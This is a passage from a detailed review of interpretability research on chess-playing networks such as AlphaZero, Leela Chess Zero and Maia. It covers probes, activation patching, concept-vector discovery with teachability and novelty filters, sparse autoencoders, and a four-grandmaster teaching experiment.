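The researchers had designed the last concept to be useless, and its effect was not statistically significant. In the ordinary network, probe accuracy was nearly the same for the bishop pair and two knights, although the bishop pair was worth twice as much in play. Across all six concepts, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the Elo loss was 0.69. It rose to 0.92 when they used a neural network as the probe and measured how much its accuracy fell after they removed the concept from training.

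These correlations are imprecise because they rest on only six concepts. Removing positions may also have kept a network from learning other things, although the damage looked specific, since the version trained without any bishop-pair advantages undervalued the second bishop. The comparison between bishops and knights still shows that probe accuracy alone cannot rank concepts by importance.

### Changing what Leela's network computes

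Researchers can test whether a network uses an internal representation by altering it and seeing how the output changes. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) used this method to test whether Leela Chess Zero's policy takes future moves into account even when no tree search is running.

The network they studied is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. In every layer, components called attention heads move information between squares. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which determine how much each square receives from each of the others.

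Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network could solve but a weaker version could not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, it should already be using information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

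They tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but not the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original board but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed board. If this lowered the probability Leela gave to the correct move, Leela had been using the information stored at that square.

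They measured confidence in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the first move's target and the square they had changed, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% to 37%.

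The researchers also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's target square back to the first's. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting the single attention weight linking those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect. A probe predicted the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random settings.

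In these puzzles, the network contains information about a future move and uses it. The researchers selected difficult puzzles that Leela solves, so the result doesn't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. The result also concerns only future moves, so it doesn't establish that AlphaZero uses king safety or any other concept that McGrath and colleagues found with probes.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The effects weakened for later moves, and the seventh seemed close to the limit. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the network was roughly undecided between two first moves. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, as one would expect if it were comparing them.

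Probes could read the opponent's replies from the network, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect when they differed from the squares of the player's own moves. The network may store the replies without using them, or it may use them in a way that patching one square at a time misses. Finding no effect is therefore weaker evidence than finding one. Cruz also leaves open whether the network is planning or has learned sophisticated patterns that produce similar results.

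### Correct moves that the last layers reject

Even when a network computes and uses the right answer, other factors can outweigh it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) connected each layer of Leela's network directly to its policy output to see which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. They found thousands of puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output ranked another move higher.

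They selected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and repeated the look-ahead experiments. The effects were similar to those for solved puzzles but somewhat smaller. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. But in 97.0% of cases the network's value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move its policy chose.

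The researchers suspected that the last layers had a general preference for safe play. To check, they calculated how much the moves favoured by each layer would change a concept c, such as king safety:

Δc(layer) = Σ p(m) · [c(after m) − c(before)]

Here p(m) is the probability the layer assigns to move m, and c comes from Stockfish 8's formulas, as in the AlphaZero study. Suppose a layer assigns 75% to a move that improves king safety by 0.2 and 25% to a move that worsens it by 0.4. The expected change is 0.15 − 0.10, or 0.05. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

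Sandmann and colleagues then shifted the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, although the network failed 129 puzzles it had previously solved. Random shifts helped much less.

This is the most direct evidence that something close to a human concept affects the choice of move. However, the researchers chose the direction of the shift by calculating which change in activations would alter the network's preference for moves that reduce threats, so an effect on that preference was expected. The informative result is that the shift restored so many correct moves. The experiment doesn't show that a direction found by a probe would work equally well.

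When the researchers ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits, so the puzzles also don't mean that the training goal was wrong. The network probably never saw such positions in training and applied a preference that usually works. With enough search, the full engine finds the correct moves.

### What happens when the starting position changes

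Probe results also depend on the positions used to train the probe. If all the examples of a knight outpost come from familiar openings, the probe may learn to recognise those openings instead of the outpost. Testing on Chess960 positions can reveal this, because Chess960 shuffles the back-row pieces before the game and makes memorised openings useless.

Lomasov and colleagues used it to study a transformer with 270 million parameters and 18 layers. This network learned from Stockfish's evaluations, not from self-play, and chooses moves without search. It plays standard chess at about 2750 Elo but drops to nearly amateur level in Chess960.

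The researchers took positions for six concepts from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 standard chess positions that experts had labelled by theme. They added 240 Chess960 positions, 40 per concept, with labels from players rated above 2200. At layers 2, 5, 10 and 15, they trained three kinds of probe. Their most accurate one looked for a direction along which positions with the concept score higher than positions without it, and gave these results:

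| Concept | Standard chess only | Trained on standard, tested on Chess960 | Chess960 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing a-, b- and c-pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Advancing f-, g- and h-pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

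Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop in probe accuracy on Chess960 as 10–20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding. Their detailed results show smaller drops, between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points across the three kinds of probe. Most of the accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing remained when the starting position changed.

The probes may account for some of the loss, because they had learned only from standard positions. Accuracy remained low even when the researchers trained them on Chess960, but 40 examples per concept are very few for a probe that reads 1,024 activations. The network's poor play in Chess960 is better evidence that it depends on familiar positions, though this doesn't show which concepts fail to carry over.

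The drift towards "alien" representations that the researchers report is a fall in probe accuracy between the early layers (2 and 5) and layer 15. It also appears with another of their probes, logistic regression. In the hardest case, pawn play in the centre, they trained the probe in the table on standard chess and tested it on Chess960, and its accuracy fell from 75% at layer 2 to below 50% at layer 15.

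### Drift from human concepts, or a limit of the probes?

As with AlphaZero's material score, the deeper layers may be moving away from human concepts or discarding intermediate results. They may also keep the same information in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

Pálsson and Björnsson showed that a linear probe can miss information that a network still holds. They trained a network to compress a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then reconstruct it. As training went on, a linear probe became worse at telling from the 32 numbers whether White had a queen, while the reconstructed position showed this more and more reliably. The information must still have been in the 32 numbers, because the network reconstructed the position from them alone. A neural-network probe measured it more accurately. The researchers call the set-up somewhat contrived, and the same thing may not happen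 in layer 15 of a chess transformer.

Lomasov and colleagues' third probe was a small neural network, and its accuracy also fell with depth. But it scored only 57–67% on the standard positions, lower than the other two probes. This probe reads the network's entire input sequence, while the others read only the activations at the entry for the chosen move. With suitable settings it could reproduce the logistic regression exactly, so its lower score must come from how it was fitted, probably with too few examples. It is too weak to rule out that the concepts remain in some nonlinear form.

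The high scores in early layers may also arise because the network's chosen move, which should be easy to read near the input, hints at the concept. For example, a b-pawn push is by itself a clue that the position belongs to the set about advancing pawns on that side. Comparing the probes with ones fitted to the raw input or to an untrained network would help separate such clues from what the network had learned, but the study compares its probes only with one another.

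Other networks don't show a general loss of human concepts with depth. Tomlin and colleagues found Go players' terms most readable in later layers, and in Hex the last layers were best for concepts that could decide the game at once. In Leela, the last layers make choices that fit familiar ideas about safety. They also contribute most of its strength: in a tournament between the layers, the policy read from layer 11 had a rating of 1117, compared with 2268 for the complete network. (The output was trained to read only the last layer, so the earlier layers may contain more than their ratings suggest.)

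Some evidence also supports discarding. Cruz found that future moves became much harder to read in Leela's last layer, after earlier layers had used them, and suggests that this is because the output mainly needs information about the next move. Information about pawn structure could similarly be useful for choosing a move and unnecessary afterwards.

On this evidence, strong play does not require a network to move away from human concepts. Lomasov and colleagues show that six human labels become harder to read in one network, but they do not identify anything that replaces them. A better test would be to train linear and nonlinear probes on many more positions, then alter the concept at each layer and measure the effect on the chosen move. If only the linear probe failed, the network would still represent the concept in another form. If both probes failed and altering the concept no longer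 changed the move, the network would probably have stopped using it.

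## An algorithm that searches AlphaZero for concepts humans lack

McGrath and colleagues ended *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* by asking, "can we go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new?" Several of them then worked with Lisa Schut of the University of Oxford on a method for doing this.

A linear probe needs labels from people, but Schut and colleagues get their labels from AlphaZero's search. When the search ranks one line of play above another, the two lines produce different activations in the network, and part of that difference may reflect a concept behind the choice. They turn these differences into many candidate concept vectors, then discard the vectors that don't help a weaker network play better and those that human games account for as well as AlphaZero's games do.

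### Where two versions of AlphaZero disagree

The search starts with two versions of AlphaZero that are 75 Elo points apart. Schut and colleagues go through AlphaZero's games and keep the positions in which the two policies rank different moves highest. Both versions are very strong, so the differences between them probably reflect what AlphaZero learned late in training. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the 2023 preprint, reports using 1,308 games and 3,974 positions.

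The researchers reasonably expect late concepts to be more complex, but a late concept need not be new to people. The bishop pair, for example, shows most clearly very late in AlphaZero's training, and every club player knows about it. Two networks can also disagree about moves that are equally good, as AlphaZero's training runs did over the Berlin defence. This step therefore narrows the search to promising positions and leaves testing for novelty until later.

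### Comparing the chosen line with rejected ones

Schut and colleagues look for dynamic concepts, which appear over a sequence of positions. They assume that one or more concepts motivate each plan, and that plans in similar situations share intermediate goals, such as winning a particular piece or controlling more of the board.

In one of the researchers' examples, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king on f8. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. This is slow and gives Black a chance to reorganise, but the researchers report that it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Someone who saw only one position from the middle of the manoeuvre might not notice a plan.

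From a given position, the tree search produces the line that AlphaZero rates as best for both sides. The tree also contains lines that AlphaZero examined and rejected, which have a lower estimated value or fewer visits. Schut and colleagues compare the chosen line with a rejected one and distinguish three possible reasons for the choice. The chosen line may increase something desirable, such as the activity of the player's pieces, or avoid something undesirable, such as the loss of a piece. The choice may also be arbitrary because both lines are about equally good. To exclude arbitrary choices, the researchers ignore pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts.

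A single rejected line may differ from the chosen one in many irrelevant ways. The researchers therefore also take rejected alternatives after one move of the chosen line, after two moves, and so on. A vector that distinguishes the chosen line from all of these alternatives is less likely to reflect a chance difference from one of them, or to mix several unrelated ideas.

### Finding the vector

Each position in each line has a list of activations z at a given layer. The researchers look for a vector v that gives the chosen line a higher score than the rejected lines at every step:

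minimise ‖v‖₁

subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for all t ≤ T and j ≤ T̃

Here z⁺(t) stands for the activations at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻(t, j) for those at step t of the rejected line that branches off at step j. The chosen line has length T, and T̃ is usually T − 5, so that even the last rejected line is reasonably long. If a concept matters only to the player making the plan, the researchers use every second position.

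Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, makes the vector sparse, just as the penalty on McGrath and colleagues' probes makes those sparse. Schut and colleagues do this to keep irrelevant information out of a concept. The problem is convex, which means that if no small change improves a solution, no other solution is better. Standard software can therefore solve it reliably.

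As printed, the problem has a useless solution in which every entry of v is zero. All scores are then zero, so every inequality holds and the sum is as small as possible. A working version needs a further condition, such as requiring the chosen line's score to be higher by at least 1 at every step.

As an invented example with that condition, suppose a layer has two activations and each line has two positions. The chosen line gives (3, 4) and then (4, 1), and the rejected line gives (1, 2) and then (2, 2). The differences are (2, 2) and (2, −1), so a vector (a, b) has to satisfy

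2a + 2b ≥ 1 and 2a − b ≥ 1

The second activation alone doesn't work, because it is higher in the chosen line at the first step but lower at the second. The vector (0.6, 0.2) satisfies both conditions, and its absolute values add up to 0.8. The best solution is (0.5, 0), which has a total of only 0.5 and represents the "concept" of a high first activation. With this vector, the chosen line scores 1.5 and 2 at the two steps, and the rejected line scores 0.5 and 1.

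If the chosen line avoids something undesirable, the researchers reverse the inequalities. In the example, this would give (−0.5, 0), the original vector with the opposite sign. So the calculation doesn't show whether a plan pursues one thing or prevents its opposite.

Real layers are much larger. Layer 19, at the end of the network's main stack, has 16,384 activations. If the researchers compare a chosen line of ten positions with five rejected lines, they get at most 50 inequalities for 16,384 unknowns. Unless some of the 50 differences in activations are combinations of others, a vector that satisfies every inequality is certain to exist, even if no idea connects the moves. Finding a vector for one position is therefore almost no evidence of a concept, and the evidence has to come from other positions.

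### Checks on concepts people already know

Before searching for unknown concepts, the researchers tested the method on known ones, using sets of positions with and without each concept. The concepts included the presence of particular pieces, Stockfish's evaluation terms, openings and themes from the Strategic Test Suite. The preprint reports scores of 0.99 for pieces and 0.76 for Stockfish's terms, where 1 is perfect.

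The score for pieces is weak evidence about AlphaZero, since the pieces are given directly in the input. Stockfish's terms are a harder test. If guessing gives 0.5, as it does when choosing between present and absent, 0.76 is about halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Some of the shortfall may reflect real differences between AlphaZero's assessment and Stockfish's formulas, as in the positions where McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's assessment already took into account the coming capture of a queen. These checks also use labels that people supplied, so they show that the optimisation can recover a concept when someone knows which positions contain it, but the search for new concepts has no such labels.

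The preprint also describes an amplification test. The researchers strengthen a concept in a position by pushing the network's activations along the concept's vector, then see how the network's choice of move changes. If it shifts towards moves that fit the concept, the vector has some influence on play. But any large enough push could change a move, so the effect has to be specific to the vector. Sandmann and colleagues checked for this in their work on Leela by comparing their shift with random ones.

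The PNAS version puts the checks on known concepts in the supplement and doesn't mention amplification in the main text. Its argument for the new concepts therefore depends mainly on the two filters and on the experiment with four grandmasters, who all solved more puzzles after studying AlphaZero's lines.

### Filtering for teachability

If a vector stands for a real concept, that concept should be teachable. Schut and colleagues first collect prototype positions for each vector. They run AlphaZero's search on many positions, compare the chosen line with a rejected one, and keep a position if the vector scores the chosen line at least as high as the rejected one at every step.

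Some positions will pass by luck. If each of ten steps were an independent coin flip, about one position in 1,000 would pass, and the real share should be higher because successive positions in a line resemble each other. The researchers therefore randomly split the prototypes into a training set and a test set. If the prototypes have nothing in common, studying the training set shouldn't help much with the test set.

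The student is an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that has learned chess but doesn't seem to have learned the concept. To choose it, the researchers measure how often each checkpoint's top move in a prototype matches the teacher's. They take the latest checkpoint that matches in fewer than 20% of cases.

They then train the student to imitate the teacher's policy on the training prototypes. The measure they reduce is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

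KL = Σ π_t(m) · ln[π_t(m) / π_s(m)]

Here π_t(m) is the probability that the teacher gives to move m, and π_s(m) is the student's. Suppose a position has two sensible moves. The teacher gives them 80% and 20%, and the student gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is 0.8 · ln 4 + 0.2 · ln 0.25, or about 0.83. If training brings the student to 60% and 40%, the divergence falls to about 0.09, and the student's top move is now the same as the teacher's. On the test set, the researchers check only whether the top moves match.

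Almost any lesson from a much stronger player might help a weak one, so the researchers trained a comparison student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These positions also came with AlphaZero's choices and contained meaningful plans. In the examples the paper shows, which use students taken from 16,000 iterations into training, the student that studied prototypes improved much more on unseen prototypes than the comparison student.

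It also improved more on random positions, which is odd if the prototypes teach one specific idea. The concepts may be useful in many kinds of position, or the prototypes may simply be more instructive than average. A stricter control would use prototypes of a different concept. If those helped just as much, the benefit would come from studying difficult positions in general.

According to the PNAS paper, the student learned a concept as well from 50 passes through a small set of prototypes as it would have from 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play. (The preprint gives 10,000 to 100,000 and calls them epochs.) The student was faster partly because it could copy the answers of a fully trained network, while AlphaZero had to find them through self-play.

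The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, which is unsurprising because the optimisation can find a vector for nearly any position. Schut and colleagues report the figure together with the 20% rule for choosing a student, so it is unclear how many concepts failed for lack of a suitable student and how many failed because the lessons didn't work.

The test is useful because the surviving vectors pick out positions from which another network can learn something that carries over to new positions. But the student network lacks the concept because it is at an early stage of training, and a human expert may know plenty that it doesn't. The student also has the same design as its teacher and shares part of its training, so a person may not be able to learn from the positions that worked for the student.

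### Filtering for novelty

To look for concepts missing from human chess, Schut and colleagues compare positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. They run both sets through AlphaZero's network and put each set's activations in a table Z, with one row per position and one column per activation.

The rank of such a table is the number of independent directions that its rows span. For example, the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have rank 2, because the third is the sum of the other two. The researchers treat the rank, informally, as a stand-in for the number of concepts in the games. They used 17,184 positions and found these ranks:

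| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games have the higher rank at layer 19 and layer 23, which belongs to the policy output. The researchers therefore looked for new concepts in these two layers. They also preferred late layers because these tend to hold more complex concepts and are more likely to influence the choice of move.

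They then gave each concept vector a novelty score. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, writes a table as Z = UΣVᵀ and produces a list of perpendicular directions, starting with those that account for most of the variation in the activations. Call the directions from human games h₁, h₂ and so on, and those from AlphaZero's games a₁, a₂ and so on. The researchers rebuild the concept vector v as closely as possible from the first k directions in each list and compare the errors:

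novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

Both sums run from 1 to k, and the coefficients β and γ are those that make each error smallest. (Schut and colleagues write the directions as columns of U. With one row per position, those columns have 17,184 entries, too many to combine into a vector of 16,384, so they presumably mean the columns of V.)

For example, take v = (0.6, 0.8) and k = 1. If the leading human direction is (1, 0), the best reconstruction is (0.6, 0) and the squared error is 0.64. If AlphaZero's leading direction is (0, 1), the best reconstruction is (0, 0.8) and the squared error is 0.36. The novelty score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. A positive score means the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstruct the concept better than those from human games.

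AlphaZero's games have more directions than the human games, so using all of them would favour AlphaZero's side. The researchers therefore use the same number, k, from each. They repeat the calculation for various values of k and accept a concept only if its score is positive every time. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability test. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability test, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass this one.

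### How much the novelty score proves

The difference in rank is small, about 5% at layer 19 and 3.5% at layer 23. At layer 19, AlphaZero's sample spans 412 more directions than the human one, so at least 412 of its directions lie outside the span of the human sample. The human sample may also have directions that AlphaZero's lacks. A direction is also not the same as a concept, because any vector that combines several activations is a direction, whether or not it is useful in chess.

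Sample size may matter more than the researchers acknowledge. They chose 17,184 positions so that there would be more positions than activations, which keeps the sample size from capping the rank. But both ranks at layer 19 are only about half the maximum and might continue to rise with more positions, and the gap between them could then grow or shrink.

The difference in later layers may also arise because AlphaZero's positions are more varied than human ones. In the PNAS version, but not the preprint, Schut and colleagues respond that AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower rank than human games at the input. They conclude that something other than variety must explain the difference.

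This argument is weaker than it looks. The network's input records which kind of piece stands on which square, so 12 kinds of piece on 64 squares give 768 possible entries for the current board. Once a sample contains nearly every kind of piece on nearly every square, new combinations can hardly raise its rank any further. Ranks of 730 and 728 are probably close to this limit.

Two samples can have the same rank at the input even when one is more varied. For example, with two yes-or-no inputs, x and y, one sample might contain the cases (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a second might also contain (1, 1). Both have rank 2. If a later layer computes x, y and the product xy, the first sample still has rank 2 because xy is always zero, but the second has rank 3, only because it includes the combination (1, 1). In chess, such a combination could be part of a deep new idea or just an unusual arrangement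 of pieces.

Both sets of games also pass through AlphaZero's network, which learned entirely from games against itself. It may well have developed more detailed features for the positions that come up most often in those games. The "human" directions describe how the network responds to positions that people have reached, and nothing in the calculation represents what a grandmaster thinks about a position.

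The origin of the concept vectors also tilts the individual scores towards AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues derive the vectors from lines that begin in AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games should have an advantage in rebuilding them. The filter requires this advantage to be positive for every k but sets no minimum size. One useful test would be to derive vectors for familiar human plans from AlphaZero's games in the same way. If most of these also passed, the filter would be measuring where the vectors came from more than their novelty.

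Even a perfect comparison of games would not establish what people know, because strong players often prevent plans that both sides understand, so a well-known idea may seldom appear on the board. A sample of 17,184 positions will also miss many rare ideas. Conversely, human games may contain positions in which AlphaZero detects an opportunity that neither player noticed, so the filter could reject a concept that nobody understands. The novelty score is best read as evidence that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

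### Are the surviving concepts new?

Schut and colleagues address part of this problem in a passage they added for the PNAS version. They accept that judging novelty is partly subjective, because any complex new concept will be related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing material or creating a long-term weakness. But they argue that a concept can still be new in how it applies to particular arrangements of pieces. Describing the concept in words doesn't show whether it is new, because existing words will always make it sound like an existing idea.

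One prototype shows how difficult this is to judge. A natural move for White is 9. Be3, which develops a bishop. AlphaZero instead attacks with 9. Bg5, then retreats the bishop to e3 after Black moves a pawn to h6. The bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's pawn has moved and the king is more exposed. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. White is better in that line with the pawn on h6, but would be losing if it were still on h7.

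The researchers say that provoking a weakness is an old idea, but they see novelty in combining it with a queen sacrifice made for long-term gain. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on Lichess, offers a different explanation for why a grandmaster would miss such a move. People often recognize a familiar concept in a position but overlook a critical move in the variations or misjudge which of several ideas matters most. By this explanation, AlphaZero finds 9. Bg5 because it calculates better.

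The blog's explanation fits this position well, since the verdict depends on one pawn and an exact sequence of moves. It is less convincing for the teachability results, because the student network improved on unseen positions even when it used its policy without search. Something in the prototypes helped it choose better moves without calculating, although people may already know what that was.

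The prototypes of one concept can also look quite different from each other. In another position for the same concept, White plays a quiet queen move to d2 and later sacrifices a pawn on b4, in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe what the positions have in common as using the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of White's pieces. That description would fit many good moves, and they concede that it is not immediately clear what exactly the two positions share.

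The researchers connected the concept to known concepts in a graph to understand it better. The connections depend on how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. The concept in these two positions has a positive link to White's space (the territory White controls) and to recapturing material. These links agree with the moves in the examples, but such a graph can describe a discovered concept only in terms of concepts that already have names, so it would be least informative about an entirely new one.

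Lomasov and colleagues point out that Schut and colleagues studied only standard chess, so the results don't show whether the concepts carry over to Chess960. The results so far support the modest conclusion that the method can find groups of positions in which AlphaZero makes unusual choices and from which another network can learn. Chess experts would have to judge whether people already understood those choices, because the novelty filter can't be used to determine that.

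### Learning many features at once

Schut and colleagues solve a separate optimisation problem for each concept. Most later work uses a sparse autoencoder instead, a small extra network that learns thousands of features together. It converts a list of activations x into a longer list f, in which only a few entries may be active at a time, and then tries to rebuild x from f. Training reduces

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

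where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ sets the strength of the penalty on active features. Because every feature has to help rebuild activations from many positions, a pattern that occurs only once is of little use. This deals early on with a problem that Schut and colleagues had to solve by filtering, although a common pattern may still be useless for teaching.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) combined this technique with the comparison of chosen and rejected lines. Poupart trained the autoencoder on pairs of lines from Leela Chess Zero to find features that distinguish one plan from another. He interpreted the features mainly by examining them, proposed an automatic way to sort them into types, and added checks for accidental correlations. The approach could cover far more of a network than finding one vector at a time,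 but the evidence that its features matter for planning is largely qualitative.

More recent projects have applied similar tools to Maia, a family of chess networks trained to predict the moves of human players at different levels. *Chessformer* (2026) extracted 8,192 features from Maia-3 using a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but imitates a network's computation instead of rebuilding its activations. Many of the features correspond to familiar tactics such as forks and pins. Because the network has separate activations for every square, the researchers could see which squares triggered a feature, which makes the features much easier to interpret than a vector that covers the whole board.

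*Playing Dumb* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Maia-2, with 16,384 features for each of the network's two main blocks. A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the features mean anything in chess, so the researchers also measured how well the best feature matched each of 93 labelled concepts. This is a sensible way to check that the tool works, but the score doesn't measure novelty, because a feature that represented an idea nobody had named wouldn't raise it.

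Maia learns from human games, so it is unlikely to contain ideas that people lack, but it could represent human players in the teachability test. Schut and colleagues use an early version of AlphaZero as the student, and its failure on a concept doesn't show whether people know it. If a network trained to predict the moves of strong human players already chose the right moves in a concept's prototypes, the concept would probably not be new. If the network failed at first but learned quickly from examples, that would be stronger evidence of novelty than a comparison of ranks.

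*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies sparse methods to a Leela-type network, which plays beyond the human level. Its review of earlier work describes the concepts found by Schut and colleagues as "machine-specific", a stronger claim than the novelty filter justifies.

### Discovering concepts without opening the network

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) also starts by comparing a better continuation with a worse one. Its method, BinProp, uses a language model, rather than a chess network's activations, to look for properties that appear in only one of the two. The results are explicit rules that a program can check in any position.

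One example comes from a 2019 game between Magnus Carlsen and Viswanathan Anand. Anand, playing Black, moved a pawn to d4, while Stockfish preferred a move to c4. BinProp compares what follows each move and explains the choice by the properties that differ.

Press and Golubev judge an explanation by how well the recurring pattern it describes, its motif, applies to new positions. Current language models did poorly when asked for explanations directly, often relying on superficial observations about the board. BinProp nearly tripled their average score. It also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi without further adjustment.

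Like the held-out prototypes of Schut and colleagues, this test rejects ideas that fit only one position. BinProp's concepts have the practical advantage that people can read them. But a language model has to express each property in terms it already has, so the method may favour ideas close to existing human vocabulary. Vectors from AlphaZero avoid this restriction, but people can't read them, so researchers have to communicate them through examples.

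*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that a person could learn a concept by talking with the model. It describes a model teaching an imaginary "superhuman chess concept 23" by giving examples and quizzing the person to find gaps in their understanding. The person then has to predict whether the concept is present in new positions.

A test like this would also help with the vectors from AlphaZero. A grandmaster may find AlphaZero's move in a puzzle through good calculation, or miss it because of a calculation error. Asking which of two lines shows more of the concept would better separate understanding from calculation. The vector already assigns a score to every position in both lines, so researchers could compare the grandmaster's answer with those scores.

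## An experiment in which four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's concepts

Chess players can't use a concept vector directly because it is a list of thousands of numbers, so Schut and colleagues taught the concepts through examples. They gave four grandmasters puzzles based on concepts that had passed both filters, showed them AlphaZero's answers, and then tested them on new puzzles from the same concepts. All four solved a larger share of the new puzzles than of the first set.

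### The players

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names the four grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues call them former or current world champions, which covers several titles. Kramnik and Gukesh have both held the main world title, though Gukesh won it only in December 2024, more than a year after the preprint reported the results. Hou is a former women's world champion, and Vachier-Lagrave won the 2021 world championship in blitz, a very fast form of chess. The paper reports the four players' scores anonymously.

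The researchers wanted such strong players because of an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone of tasks that a learner can't yet manage alone but can manage with help from someone more capable. If AlphaZero has concepts that no human has, a world champion is more likely than a club player to be able to learn them.

Kramnik had studied AlphaZero's games closely as a co-author of *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, so he may already have picked up some of its ideas and had less to learn in the experiment.

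### Three phases

Each puzzle was a prototype of a concept, and AlphaZero's move was the solution. The researchers divided the prototypes at random between the first and last phases. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase.

1. The grandmaster solves 12 or 16 puzzles and writes down the reasoning behind each move.
2. The grandmaster sees the same puzzles again, now with AlphaZero's main line and a few relevant variations.
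3. The grandmaster solves new puzzles on the same concepts, again with reasons.

According to the preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the players worked at home and had two hours, one hour and two hours for the three phases. This allowed about eight to ten minutes to solve each puzzle and four or five to study each solution. The researchers report a total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player, but only 24 to 32 were different positions, so the total must count the first set twice.

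In the second phase, the researchers showed the grandmasters only moves, without explanations in words, because a written explanation of a concept could easily be wrong and because chess coaches also teach with sets of puzzles on one theme. A coach can tell the student what the theme is, but the grandmasters saw no labels for the concepts, so they had to work out from four examples what a group of puzzles had in common.

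An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, although according to the preprint, the right move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong. This rule excludes lucky guesses, but someone had to judge the reasoning, and a judge who knows that an answer came after the teaching may judge it more leniently.

### Results

The preprint reported only percentages. The final paper also gives the number of puzzles each player solved.

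| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

The paper reports a gain of 6% for Grandmaster 4 instead of 9%. A score of 7 out of 16 would give a gain of 6%, so the researchers may have left one puzzle out of the count but not out of the percentage.

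The players solved 11 more puzzles after studying than before, and Grandmaster 1 accounts for five of those. Oddly, that player had solved none of the 12 puzzles in the first phase. The other three solved 13 of 40, and someone with the same success rate would miss all 12 only about 1% of the time. Either Grandmaster 1's concepts were unusually hard or the player approached the first phase differently, perhaps by looking for a forced win, as ordinary chess puzzles require.

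Just after seeing AlphaZero's solutions to similar positions, four of the world's best players still missed more than half of the puzzles. They missed a puzzle if they chose a different move from AlphaZero's, or chose the right move for reasons that were not accepted.

### A concept that one player may have learned

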